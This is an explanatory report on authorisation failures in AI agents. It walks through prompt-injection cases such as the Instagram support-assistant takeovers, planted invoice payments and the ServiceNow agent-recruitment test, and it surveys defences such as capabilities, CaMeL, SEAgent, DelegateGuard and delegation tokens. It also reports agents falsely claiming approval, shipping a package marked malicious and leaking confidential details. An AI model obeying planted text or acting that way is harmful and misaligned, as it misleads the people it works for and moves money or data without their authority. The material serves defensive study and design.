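In 2026 attackers exploited this weakness on a large scale. Meta had introduced an AI support assistant in March for people locked out of their accounts. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a video in which a hacker gives the assistant someone else's Instagram username and asks it to link a new email address. According to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security), the hackers could then reset the password of any account that lacked two-factor authentication.

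Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) gives a larger total, based on internal Meta documents. It reports that hackers breached about 20,000 of those accounts and took over the usernames of more than 3,500. The victims included the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017.

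Meta said the assistant had worked as intended and blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address matched the one on file for the account. Experts quoted in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) called the attack prompt injection, but Willison thought it hardly qualified. Willison's reading fits the facts better. The hackers asked directly for something they had no right to, rather than hiding instructions in a document, and a system with the necessary authority did it for them.

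Meta's explanation is consistent with that reading. A deputy can follow its instructions correctly and still cause harm if no other component checks what the requester is allowed to do. That check is unusually hard in account recovery because the requester can't log in. It has to rely on other evidence of who the requester is, such as access to the email address already on file.

Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated support agents had raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30 per cent in the previous year. According to the internal documents, Meta paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and left its other AI products running.

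### When the user has every right

An attacker who has no access to an agent can still influence it through the material it reads. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the result this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The paper groups this with Hardy's case, but here the user may be entitled to everything the agent does, and the problem is that someone else chose the action.

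Surapani and colleagues trace such an attack in six steps. In the version below, the user is the office manager, and the planted text is a request to pay a listed supplier €900.

| Step | What happens | What becomes of the authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The office manager asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox | The agent may read, and nothing more |
| 2 | The agent opens a message containing an outsider's planted text | Reading the message is within the task |
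| 3 | The text requests a payment | The text carries no authority |
| 4 | The agent passes the request to a finance agent | The read-only limit gets lost |
| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays | The credential covers the payment |
| 6 | The payment system confirms who called it | It has no record that an outsider's message prompted the call |

An enforcement point that checked only the role's and the user's limits would allow this payment, because €900 is within both. Adding the task to the intersection would stop it, because a request for a summary doesn't include paying anyone. But that works only if the limit from step 1 reaches the enforcement point, and the agent dropped it in step 4.

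A small change to the example defeats the full intersection. Suppose the office manager asks the bookkeeper to pay this week's invoices, and a dishonest supplier has added a request to one of them to settle a €900 balance that doesn't exist. The supplier is on the list, the amount is within both limits, and the task is to pay what the firm owes, so the role, the user and the task all permit the payment. To catch it, the firm also needs to know that the only reason for paying came from the supplier.

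Surapani and colleagues conclude that the harm from a planted instruction depends on the authority available when the agent obeys it, not on how cleverly the attacker wrote it. Besides checking the record of where content came from, the enforcement point should require fresh authorisation before an agent that has read untrusted text changes anything, and apply stricter rules to arguments derived from that text. Fresh authorisation would be burdensome for the bookkeeper, which reads outsiders' invoices all day and would need it for almost every payment.

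### Legitimate instructions from outsiders

Not every instruction from an outsider is an attack. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to obey the line that gives the oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore define an indirect prompt injection by two conditions that must hold together:

- at least one of the instructions behind the action came from a source that the system has not authenticated; and
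- the action does not serve the user's task.

The oven temperature meets the first condition but not the second. A line in a customer's email that makes a summarising agent send out the whole customer database meets both.

To apply this definition, a system must establish which text led to the action, where that text came from, and whether the action serves the task. Siu and colleagues treat each of these as an ideal function that real defences can only approximate. The first is especially difficult because a model's output doesn't show which sentences caused it.

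Siu and colleagues' framework is inconsistent about a kind of case that is important for payments. A shopping agent is ordering ingredients when it finds a line on the recipe page telling it to use a particular payment card. They call this a security violation, even though completing the purchase serves the user's task, because only the user should choose the card. Yet their overall formula counts following an instruction from an unauthenticated source as secure whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would classify this purchase as secure.

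The bookkeeper would face the same question if an invoice listed a new bank account for payment. The bookkeeper needs the invoice to know how much to pay, but obeying everything on it would let anyone who can forge an invoice collect the money. A workable rule has to let the bookkeeper take the amount from the invoice but the account only from the firm's own records.

### How often models comply, and what toolkits check

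*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of planted instructions on 27 models. The attacker's text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 models built for low cost attempted the action in an average of 60.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.9 per cent for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. These figures count attempts in a closed test environment, not successful thefts.

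The wording of the planted text also mattered. Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in 2.7 per cent of cases when the text was a crude command and in 45.9 per cent when it appeared to belong to the task.

Mellafe Zuvic also examined three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call, such as the payee's account, are permitted. A payment agent that relies on these defaults is therefore a deputy that will pay any account the model specifies.

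Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call against lists and limits written by the operator. It refused all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again. An earlier version accepted "not a number" as a payment amount, because that value is never greater than the ceiling. ScopeGate blocked none of ten legitimate calls, but with so few, the true rate of wrongful refusals could plausibly be as high as one in four.

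Lists of approved values work well for the firm's payments because it knows its suppliers in advance. But the lists can't be used to choose between two approved values, so ScopeGate would let the invented €900 balance through if the supplier and the amount were both on the lists.

### Capabilities that name the object

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets. The compiler would start with a capability for STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for a file of their own. The compiler would use its own capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. A customer who knew the name BILL still couldn't send debugging output to that file, because they would have no capability for it to hand over.

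The same arrangement would let the bookkeeper perform the step that the office manager doesn't have the rights to perform. The bookkeeper could hold its own capability for checking bank details and receive a separate one for paying invoice 4417. An account number in an email would have no effect by itself, because the bookkeeper would have no capability to pay that account.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a strict capability system prevents the confused deputy problem because it gives untrusted content no access to unrelated authority. This is convincing for authority the agent was never given, but less so for an agent that holds several capabilities at once. The compiler's code fixed which capability served which purpose, whereas a language model makes that choice each time from everything in its context, including text that an attacker may have written. If the bookkeeper holds capabilities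 to pay two invoices and the office manager has cancelled one, a planted line could still cause it to pay the cancelled one.

No framework that Surapani and colleagues reviewed enforces capabilities all the way from the user to the tool. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a version of capabilities for agents that also ties each one to a purpose, so the system can take into account who holds the authority and how they obtained it.

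The main drawback is less flexibility, as with narrow task grants, because nobody can foresee everything the agent will need. Systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than those built on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms, although Hardy had feared they would use up most of a system's storage. He warned, though, that systems which added capabilities to an older design sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Most firms would have to add them this way, on top of the accounts and roles they already use.

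### Mandatory rules about information flow

Under mandatory access control, the organisation sets system-wide rules that individual programs can't waive. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version for agents called SEAgent.

SEAgent keeps a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Labels on each tool record, for example, whether its output comes from an unchecked outside source and how sensitive its effects are. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change if unchecked outside information could have reached the agent calling it. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, so its protection depends on complete rules and accurate labels. In the tests, a language model proposed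 the labels and people corrected them.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet planted instructions while doing office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The attacks succeeded in 39.14 per cent of cases against an undefended agent and in none against SEAgent.

The evidence for SEAgent is thinner on deputies that act for another agent. It comes from a case study, because the researchers found no large benchmark. In it, a user installs a web-search agent whose hidden instructions make it ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent obeys the request. SEAgent blocked the action because the path to the lock began with an unverified agent. *SudoBench* (2026), a later benchmark of authorisation decisions by agents, has a category for confused deputies.

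Ji and colleagues measured lost function with a different benchmark, API-Bank, which scores whether an agent makes the right tool calls. The figures below are for SEAgent with its memory component switched on.

| Tools needed for the task | Correct calls, no defence | Correct calls, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| Two | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Three or more | 66.67% | 77.78% |
| All tasks | 72.97% | 68.29% |

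The fall for tasks with two tools is large, although Ji and colleagues call the overall difference modest. The memory component is a likelier cause than wrongful blocking. It clears the agent's context after each round so that a planted instruction can't stay there until the graph no longer shows where it came from. A model then selects which earlier material to restore, and the agent may lack something it needs. In a separate run without the memory component, SEAgent blocked no legitimate task that needed one or two tools and 5.13 per cent of those that needed more, so wrongful blocking probably didn't cause the fall.

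These results don't show how SEAgent would affect a job like the bookkeeper's. Every invoice comes from outside the firm and every payment is a sensitive change, so the rule described above would block all of the bookkeeper's payments. The firm could mark the invoice store as trusted, but then the rule would no longer protect it against a line planted in an invoice. SEAgent also lets the firm require a person's approval for each payment or write a narrower rule that examines the payee, though requiring approval brings back the problem of people who approve without reading.

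### Tracking where each value came from

SEAgent's rules apply to whole tools and agents. A finer-grained method records where each value came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines these records with a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which two models divide the work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design.

One model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the outside material. It writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the outside material and extracts the values that the program needs, but it can't call tools. For invoice 4417 the program might be:

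```
invoice = read_invoice(4417)
amount  = extract(invoice, "amount due")
account = supplier_list(4417)
pay(account, amount)
```

A planted line in the invoice can't add a second payment, because the planner finished the program without reading the invoice. The line can only change the value that the second model returns as the amount. CaMeL attaches a tag to every value that records where it came from and who may read it, and checks the tags before each tool call. The firm could therefore permit an amount taken from an invoice but refuse an account number taken from one, which is the distinction the recipe-page example required. The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities conferred a right to act.

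*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and proves that the resulting system enforces a stated security policy. The proof does not rule out what the paper calls branch steering, in which an outsider influences which of the plan's permitted actions the program takes. For example, if the program pays urgent invoices at once and holds others until Friday, a supplier can get paid sooner by marking an invoice "urgent".

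*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also inherits a flaw in how CaMeL assigns tags. Suppose a program starts with "hold payment" set to no and changes it to yes if the invoice mentions a dispute. If the invoice doesn't mention one, the value stays no and keeps its trusted tag, even though the supplier determined it by leaving the dispute out. A check based on the tag would then treat the supplier's choice as the firm's own.

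Other designs attach the labels differently. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups CaMeL with Fides, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces those labels while the agent runs. *AGATE* (2026) uses a single gate outside the model to combine records of where data came from with authority that is used up when exercised. For the bookkeeper, such a gate could refuse both an account number from the wrong source and a second payment of the same invoice.

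These methods also make agents somewhat less flexible. Surapani and colleagues note that designs that separate planning from execution give up some generality to resist planted text. If the planner can't read the invoices, its plan has to cover every kind of invoice in advance, including one with a credit note against it.

Better tagging would still not distinguish genuine data from false data that came from the same source. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated home where the owner asked it to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL followed its plan exactly and gave access to the attacker. A policy against taking IDs from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the owner's request, which relied on an ID from the same message. The firm has the same problem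 with the invented €900 balance, because the genuine amounts also come from a supplier's invoice. To tell them apart, the firm has to compare the invoice with something the supplier didn't write, such as its own record of what it ordered and received.

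## Passing authority from agent to agent

The damage in the previous section's six-step attack occurred at the fourth step, when one agent passed a request to another and a read-only limit was lost. Whoever hands over a task also hands over some authority to carry it out. A delegation chain is the sequence of principals through which authority passes, from a person to the agent that finally acts. Most proposals for securing such chains rely on attenuation, the rule that a principal can narrow authority when passing it on but never widen it.

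### How one agent recruited another

A test published in November 2025 shows what can happen without that rule. Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, set up several agents in Now Assist, a product from the business-software company ServiceNow. Costello also created a user account that could file support tickets but not read other people's, and used it to plant instructions in a ticket.

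When an administrator set an agent to work on the ticket, the agent read the planted text. Its job was to read and summarise tickets, so it enlisted a second agent that could also change records. Together they copied a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where that user could read it. In other tests, planted text led agents to make a user an administrator and to send records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on in all of these tests.

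By default, agents published to the same channel join one team and can find each other, and each runs with the rights of the person who started the conversation. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as calling the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents. Costello ran the test on agents set up for the purpose, so it shows that the attack works but not that criminals have used it.

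The requester was an administrator, so the agents needed to be limited to the task itself, categorising one ticket. AppOmni recommends that a person confirm each sensitive action and that administrators split agents into small teams, each able to do one task. Small teams reduce the number of agents that a hijacked agent can recruit, but they don't give a recruited agent any information about what the original task allowed.

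### What should travel with a request

For the original limits to reach the enforcement point, each agent in the chain needs to pass on six facts: who made the request, who is acting now, what that party may do, for what purpose, until when, and how many more times the task may be delegated.

Suppose the firm adds an orchestrator, an instance that splits up requests and gives each part to another role. On Wednesday the office manager asks it to settle the week's invoices by Friday, for at most €3,000 in total. The firm's purchase order for the goods on invoice 4417 sets a ceiling of €700, and the invoice itself is for €640. The authority could narrow like this:

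| | Orchestrator receives | Bookkeeper receives | Payment tool receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Office manager | Office manager | Office manager |
| Who is acting | Orchestrator | Bookkeeper | Payment tool, for the bookkeeper |
| Allowed | Read invoices; pay listed suppliers up to €1,000 each, €3,000 in all | Read invoice 4417; pay its supplier once, up to €700 | Pay that supplier €640, once |
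| Purpose | Settle the week's invoices | Settle invoice 4417 | Settle invoice 4417 |
| Valid for | Until Friday at 17:00 | One hour | Five minutes |
| Further hops | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If A₀ is everything the office manager may do, and Aₙ is what remains after n hops, attenuation requires

A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

Now suppose the orchestrator forwards the office manager's own sign-in token, which is valid for eight hours, and the bookkeeper forwards it again.

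| Event | Narrowed chain | Forwarded token |
|---|---|---|
| A planted line makes the bookkeeper try to pay another supplier €900 | Refused | Paid |
| A thief copies the payment tool's credential | At most one payment of €640, to the right supplier, within five minutes | Repeated payments of up to €1,000 for the rest of the eight hours |
| An auditor reads the log | Office manager, orchestrator, bookkeeper | Office manager |

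One drawback of attenuation is that the orchestrator must hold authority for €3,000 of payments it never makes, because it can't pass on authority it doesn't have. In a similar chain described in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, only the agent that moves the money has banking authority. The other agents only need to verify that each request came from an authorised party.

The intersection rule lets the firm combine the two approaches. The orchestrator's role doesn't include making payments, so the payment system would reject a direct call from it, even if its grant allowed payments. A hijacked orchestrator could still delegate bad payments within the €3,000 limit, which is a reason to keep outsiders' text away from it.

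### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is a standard that lets a program pass on authority by trading one token for another. The bookkeeper would send the authorisation server a subject token representing the office manager and an actor token representing itself. It would also name the payment system as the target and state the scope it wants. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token.

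Like OpenFGA, the standard distinguishes acting as someone (impersonation) from acting on their behalf (delegation). A delegation token can name both the office manager and the bookkeeper. An "act" entry identifies the party now acting, and earlier actors sit inside it:

```
{
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "scope": "pay-invoice-4417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bookkeeper",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
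  }
}
```

The standard allows a service that receives the token to base its decision only on the token's main entries and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". If a payment request had passed through the inbox assistant, which reads strangers' mail, the payment system could record that fact but could not refuse the payment because of it.

That rule applies to the service receiving the token. The authorisation server can still refuse an exchange, and it can use an optional "may_act" entry to check who may act for the subject. The firm could therefore block payment requests from the inbox assistant when the server issues the token. But the standard doesn't require a new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting a token's scope and lifetime to prevent abuse, but leave the details to each deployment.

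The history is also hard to verify. The standard doesn't require a separate signature for each step, so a service has to trust the server that wrote the whole list. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a path across several exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the path a token discloses. For example, a firm might want to prove the chain to its bank without listing its internal agents.

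### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token exchange needs a server at every hop. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced an alternative called macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting anyone. Holders can add restrictions, called caveats, but not remove them.

Macaroons achieve this with HMAC, a function that turns a message and a secret key into a short code. Computing the code is easy, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the key. The firm's payment system keeps a secret k and issues a token with an identifier and a first code. Each later holder uses the existing code as the key for the next:

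s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the supplier of invoice 4417")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most €700")

The orchestrator gives the bookkeeper the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but neither s₀ nor s₁. The bookkeeper can add a third caveat by computing s₃, but it can't remove the €700 limit without s₁. The payment system repeats the calculation from k and accepts the token only if the last code matches and the payment satisfies every caveat.

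A service needs the secret key k to check a macaroon, and any service with k can also create one. Later designs avoid this with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the private key's holder can make. One recent proposal is *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its tokens list the tools an agent may call and the permitted arguments. A token's holder can derive another with equal or narrower authority, within the original's limits on delegation depth and lifetime.

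Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, similarly aims to let any enforcement point verify offline that each token in the chain carries no more authority than the one before it. Asor would limit magnitude as well as scope and time, which suits payments. The drawback is that a service checking offline won't detect that the office manager has cancelled the task.

### Transaction tokens

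A third approach fixes the facts about a request when it enters an organisation. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes short-lived signed tokens for use within a trust domain, a group of systems under common security policies. When a request arrives, a gateway exchanges the outside credential for a token that records the requester, the purpose and selected details of the call. Internal services check the token and pass it along. Because the token is signed, the bookkeeper couldn't change €640 to €6,400 without the payment system detecting it.

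Each token should expire within minutes and specify its purpose as narrowly as possible. In the basic flow, however, every service gets the same token, so authority narrows only once, at the point of entry. An IETF working group plans to submit the proposal for approval in December 2026.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the design to chains of agents. A central token service replaces the token whenever a new agent takes over. The new token identifies the original requester, the first agent and the current agent, and its hop count is one higher than the old token's. The service refuses to issue a new token above a maximum hop count, which stops agents from delegating to each other in an endless loop.

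Raut's tokens can also carry an assurance level, which can never rise along the chain. If an outside assistant with a low level asks the firm's highly trusted bookkeeper for a payment, the request stays at the low level. The payment system can legitimately consider the path this way, because the level is separate from the history that services must ignore under token exchange.

In token exchange, the outermost "act" entry names the current actor, but in Raut's draft it always names the first agent. A service that applied the token-exchange rule to a token that follows Raut's draft would mistake the first agent for the current actor. Raut's draft is an individual proposal, and this version expired on 23 November 2026.

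### Grants checked by a monitor outside the model

*DelegateGuard*, from October 2026, turns attenuation into a working system. Each agent holds a grant with seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the holder, p the purpose, L the kinds of data it may move, O the operations it may perform, S the destinations it may send data to, d the number of further hops, and r a mark that shows whether somebody has revoked the grant. An agent can create a child grant only if

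- the child's purpose falls within the parent's;
- its data, operations and destinations are subsets of the parent's; and
- its number of further hops is smaller.

The first grant in a chain, the root grant, comes from a trusted component that translates the user's task into permissions. The prototype uses templates for this. Data labels come from the systems that store the data, such as the mail server, not from the model. A monitor outside the model checks every delegation and every action that moves data. It allows an action only if the grant covers it and nobody has revoked that grant or any grant above it.

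In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator assigns the formatting to a worker. The worker's grant lets it transform the text and send it to the user. The contract contains a planted instruction to send the restrictive clauses to an outside address, but the monitor blocks this because the address isn't in the worker's grant. It would also block the orchestrator from adding the address to that grant, since the orchestrator's own grant doesn't include it.

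The benchmark combines five office workflows, three ways of planting text and three kinds of attack, for 45 cases. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 cases respectively. The monitor blocked every attempt and allowed all 45 legitimate counterparts. This result mainly confirms that the code follows its rules, because every attack needed something outside the grant. The attempt rates are also weak evidence about current flagship models, which are far more capable.

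A test of complete workflows is more informative. Each control faced 45 attacked runs, in which scripted agents made the proposals:

| Control | Attacked runs that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| *DelegateGuard* | 20% | 100% |

By this measure the monitor did no better than a fixed list. It did do better in ten other cases, all of which it blocked and the list allowed. In five of these, a worker tried to act after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, a worker tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

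The remaining leaks came from a code-review workflow, whose legitimate output is a comment that outsiders can read. The paper proves that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of data cannot prevent these leaks, because it must treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret identically. If it permits the first, it also permits the second. The bookkeeper could leak data in the same way through the reference line of a payment, which the supplier sees. Preventing this requires checking the content as well as the authority.

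Each decision took 1 to 2 microseconds, so speed is not an obstacle. A careless root grant is the greater danger. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to the root grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. To handle the firm's payments, the prototype would also need to add amounts and expiry times to its grants.

### What common frameworks and standards provide

*Delegation Without Trust* examines whether an agent under an attacker's complete control could exceed the authority it received. The paper covers four widely used ways of building or connecting agents. Its findings come from running a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading the specification of MCP, the convention for connecting agents to tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on delegated authority. None is presented as an authorisation system, so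 developers have to add the limits themselves.

MCP did somewhat better. Its tokens work only with the server they name, and the server checks them outside the model. But its specification has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. In practice, servers often omit even the protection it specifies. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, which the paper cites, found that over 40 per cent of 7,973 live servers offered tools without authentication.

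The paper then compared existing standards against eight requirements. The table shows its assessments of three of these standards, including SPIFFE, the system for identifying running software.

| Requirement | Token exchange | SPIFFE | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority can be traced to a person | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Each hop can only narrow authority | Partly | No | Yes |
| A stolen token is useless elsewhere | No | Yes | Partly |
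| Credentials are short-lived | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Keys change automatically | No | Yes | No |
| Revocation reaches enforcement points | No | Partly | Partly |
| The log is complete and tamper-evident | Partly | No | No |
| Decisions happen outside the model | No | No | Yes |

No standard covers the whole list, but one often covers what another lacks. The researchers therefore built a broker that combines them. At each hop, the broker issues a short-lived token limited to the subtask and tied to the receiving agent's identity. It then checks every tool call.

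Across 2,000 delegation scenarios generated in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 with a forwarded credential. The ratio means little by itself, because it would grow with a larger environment. The useful result is that, with the broker, the damage depended on the size of the task and not on the size of the organisation.

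The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim's software identity, so the protection is only as strong as the system that issues those identities. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not yet tested the broker with a live model.

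### When an agent upstream is compromised

A narrow token limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent's judgement reliable. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how far a compromise spreads. Their pipeline had a supervisor that assigned each task, a researcher that gathered information, a validator that approved or rejected the action, and an executor that carried it out on an email database. They ran a set of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times.

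In the first attack, a routine that approved everything replaced the validator. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe task. When execution required a signed token tied to the task and a separate policy check on whether the action was allowed, the executor carried out no unsafe tasks, even though the validator was still compromised.

The researchers also tested each check separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy check stopped every attack, but the signed token stopped none because the attacker could sign a false approval. The token should still prevent forgery by an attacker without the key, but the researchers didn't test that.

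The first version of the policy copied the answer key, so its perfect score showed only that the executor enforced the policy it was given. A second version, a handwritten list of permitted actions, also stopped every unsafe task. But the same team wrote both the list and the tasks, and a firm would find it harder to write a complete list for work it had not seen.

In the second attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a false claim that somebody had already approved the task. This led to no unsafe actions, even without the checks, but it caused the validator to block 49.1 per cent of legitimate tasks. An extra model call that removed such claims before the validator read them cut this to 7.4 per cent. It also led the validator to approve 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, which the policy check then stopped. The planted claims were conspicuous, and subtler ones would probably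 be harder to remove.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Attenuation limits each grant to the authority of its parent, but it doesn't limit the combined effect of several grants. If the orchestrator gives two bookkeepers €3,000 each, neither grant exceeds the orchestrator's own authority, but only something like the shared payment counter described earlier stops them from spending €6,000 between them. The firm could instead treat authority as a budget, so that whatever the orchestrator gives one bookkeeper is no longer available to the other.

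In an example from O'Reilly, an agent that is allowed to read quarterly revenue asks a second agent for a chart, and the second agent sends the figures to an outside service to draw it. Each agent acts within its scope as it understands it, but the figures leave the company without anyone's approval. A monitor that tracks data labels and destinations can catch this if the original grant doesn't include the outside service. If the service is approved for other work, the system also needs to know which data may go there.

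Purposes are harder still to enforce, because many cannot be written as scopes. An email asking a supplier for a credit note and one promising early payment may use the same tool, data and recipient. *DelegateGuard* records purposes as short hierarchical names, such as "format" within "summarise contract". In its tests, an attacker gained nothing by inventing a purpose, because the limits on data and destinations still applied. This implies that the purpose adds no protection when two uses need the same data, operations and destinations.

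Instructions can also change between hops. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found agents that dropped, narrowed or broadened their principals' instructions, including price ceilings and approval requirements, when they delegated part of a task. A ceiling that exists only in the written instructions can therefore disappear at any hop. If the token carries the €700 ceiling, the payment system will apply it even if an orchestrator leaves it out of the instructions.

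### Cancelled tasks and orphaned agents

Suppose the office manager discovers at 10:15 that the goods on invoice 4417 never arrived, and cancels the task. The bookkeeper already has its own token. Under the token exchange standard, revoking the original token doesn't necessarily revoke those derived from it. Jones and colleagues call the exchange "a one-time event" and leave each deployment to pass on the cancellation. Transaction tokens can outlast the credential used to obtain them if the token service's policy allows it.

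Short token lifetimes limit how long a missed cancellation can cause trouble, but even a token that expires after five minutes gives the payment tool enough time to make a payment. The monitor in *DelegateGuard* is stricter. Revoking a grant also revokes everything below it, and the monitor checks the whole chain for every action. The firm would then depend on a central service being available for every payment.

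Stopping everything at once can cause errors. If the bookkeeper has sent the money but not yet updated the ledger, revoking all its authority leaves the accounts wrong. The firm might let a cancelled agent finish recording what it has done but block any new payments.

A sub-agent becomes orphaned when it keeps running after the agent or task that started it has ended. Work queues make this likely, because a helper may start a job long after the orchestrator queued it. Cascading revocation handles orphans of cancelled tasks. But if a task ends normally and nobody revokes its grants, an orphaned helper keeps its authority unless the grant has an expiry time, and grants in the prototype have none.

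A hop limit doesn't prevent sub-agents from being orphaned when their parent agent is gone, because it restricts the length of a chain and not the number of sub-agents at each step. The firm would need a list of running sub-agents, each with a named parent and an end time, so that it could shut down the orphaned ones.

### Chains between organisations

Inside the firm, one administrator can revoke a token or stop an agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and none of them can control all the agents. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. If the bookkeeper asks a supplier's agent to correct an invoice, the firm can cancel its own request but can't stop whatever the supplier's agent has started.

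Transaction tokens don't solve this by themselves, because each is valid only within one trust domain. A chain of signatures that both organisations accept would let them verify who authorised a request, but not whether the information in it was true.

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied this setting in more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, software releases and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials and could reach the others only by message. The agents ran on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. No agent in any run went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. If a supplier's agent said the supplier's bank details had changed, a bookkeeping agent that behaved this way would accept the claim without checking it.

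Some agents acted on approvals that had lapsed. In one negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed" although its lead had found no record of any approval. In a software release, the security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it anyway because the warning was only a message. Records also lost the link between an action and the instruction that authorised it, so nobody could trace the action.

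Such failures could go unnoticed when the task succeeded. Two agents negotiating over a service failure agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the service failure. The researchers relied partly on automated tagging, and they claim only to show which failures occur, not how often.

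One recommendation is to build checks into the rules of the exchange instead of relying on agents to start them. For example, messages could have separate fields for where a claim came from and who may see it. In one auction, some bidders' agents were deceptive, but the sale still went to the right buyer because the rules awarded it to the highest authorised bid.

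## How well a model keeps to a role it is only told about

A token that covers one payment of €640 restricts a bookkeeper instance whatever its model outputs. But the model is told its role in a written description, and how closely it follows that description depends on its training.

### How a role reaches the model

At each step the harness sends the model a list of messages, and each message has a label that shows its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five labels. If the firm rented an OpenAI model, the bookkeeper's context might look like this:

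| Label | Who writes the message | In the bookkeeper's context |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Rules for the product |
| Developer | The customer who builds the application | "You are the bookkeeper. Pay only listed suppliers." |
| User | The person using the application | The office manager's request to pay invoice 4417 |
| Assistant | The model | Its own earlier steps |
| Tool | A program the model has called | The text of invoice 4417 |

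The software around the model sets these labels, which OpenAI calls "roles". They record where a message came from and don't give access to anything. The deploying firm's description of the job, which many people would call the system prompt, goes under the developer label because OpenAI keeps the system label for itself. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google use four levels in a similar order, and all three companies train their models to give priority to instructions from higher levels.

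### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. In the October 2025 version it has six levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec that nobody can override, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks.
2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer: here, the firm's instructions.
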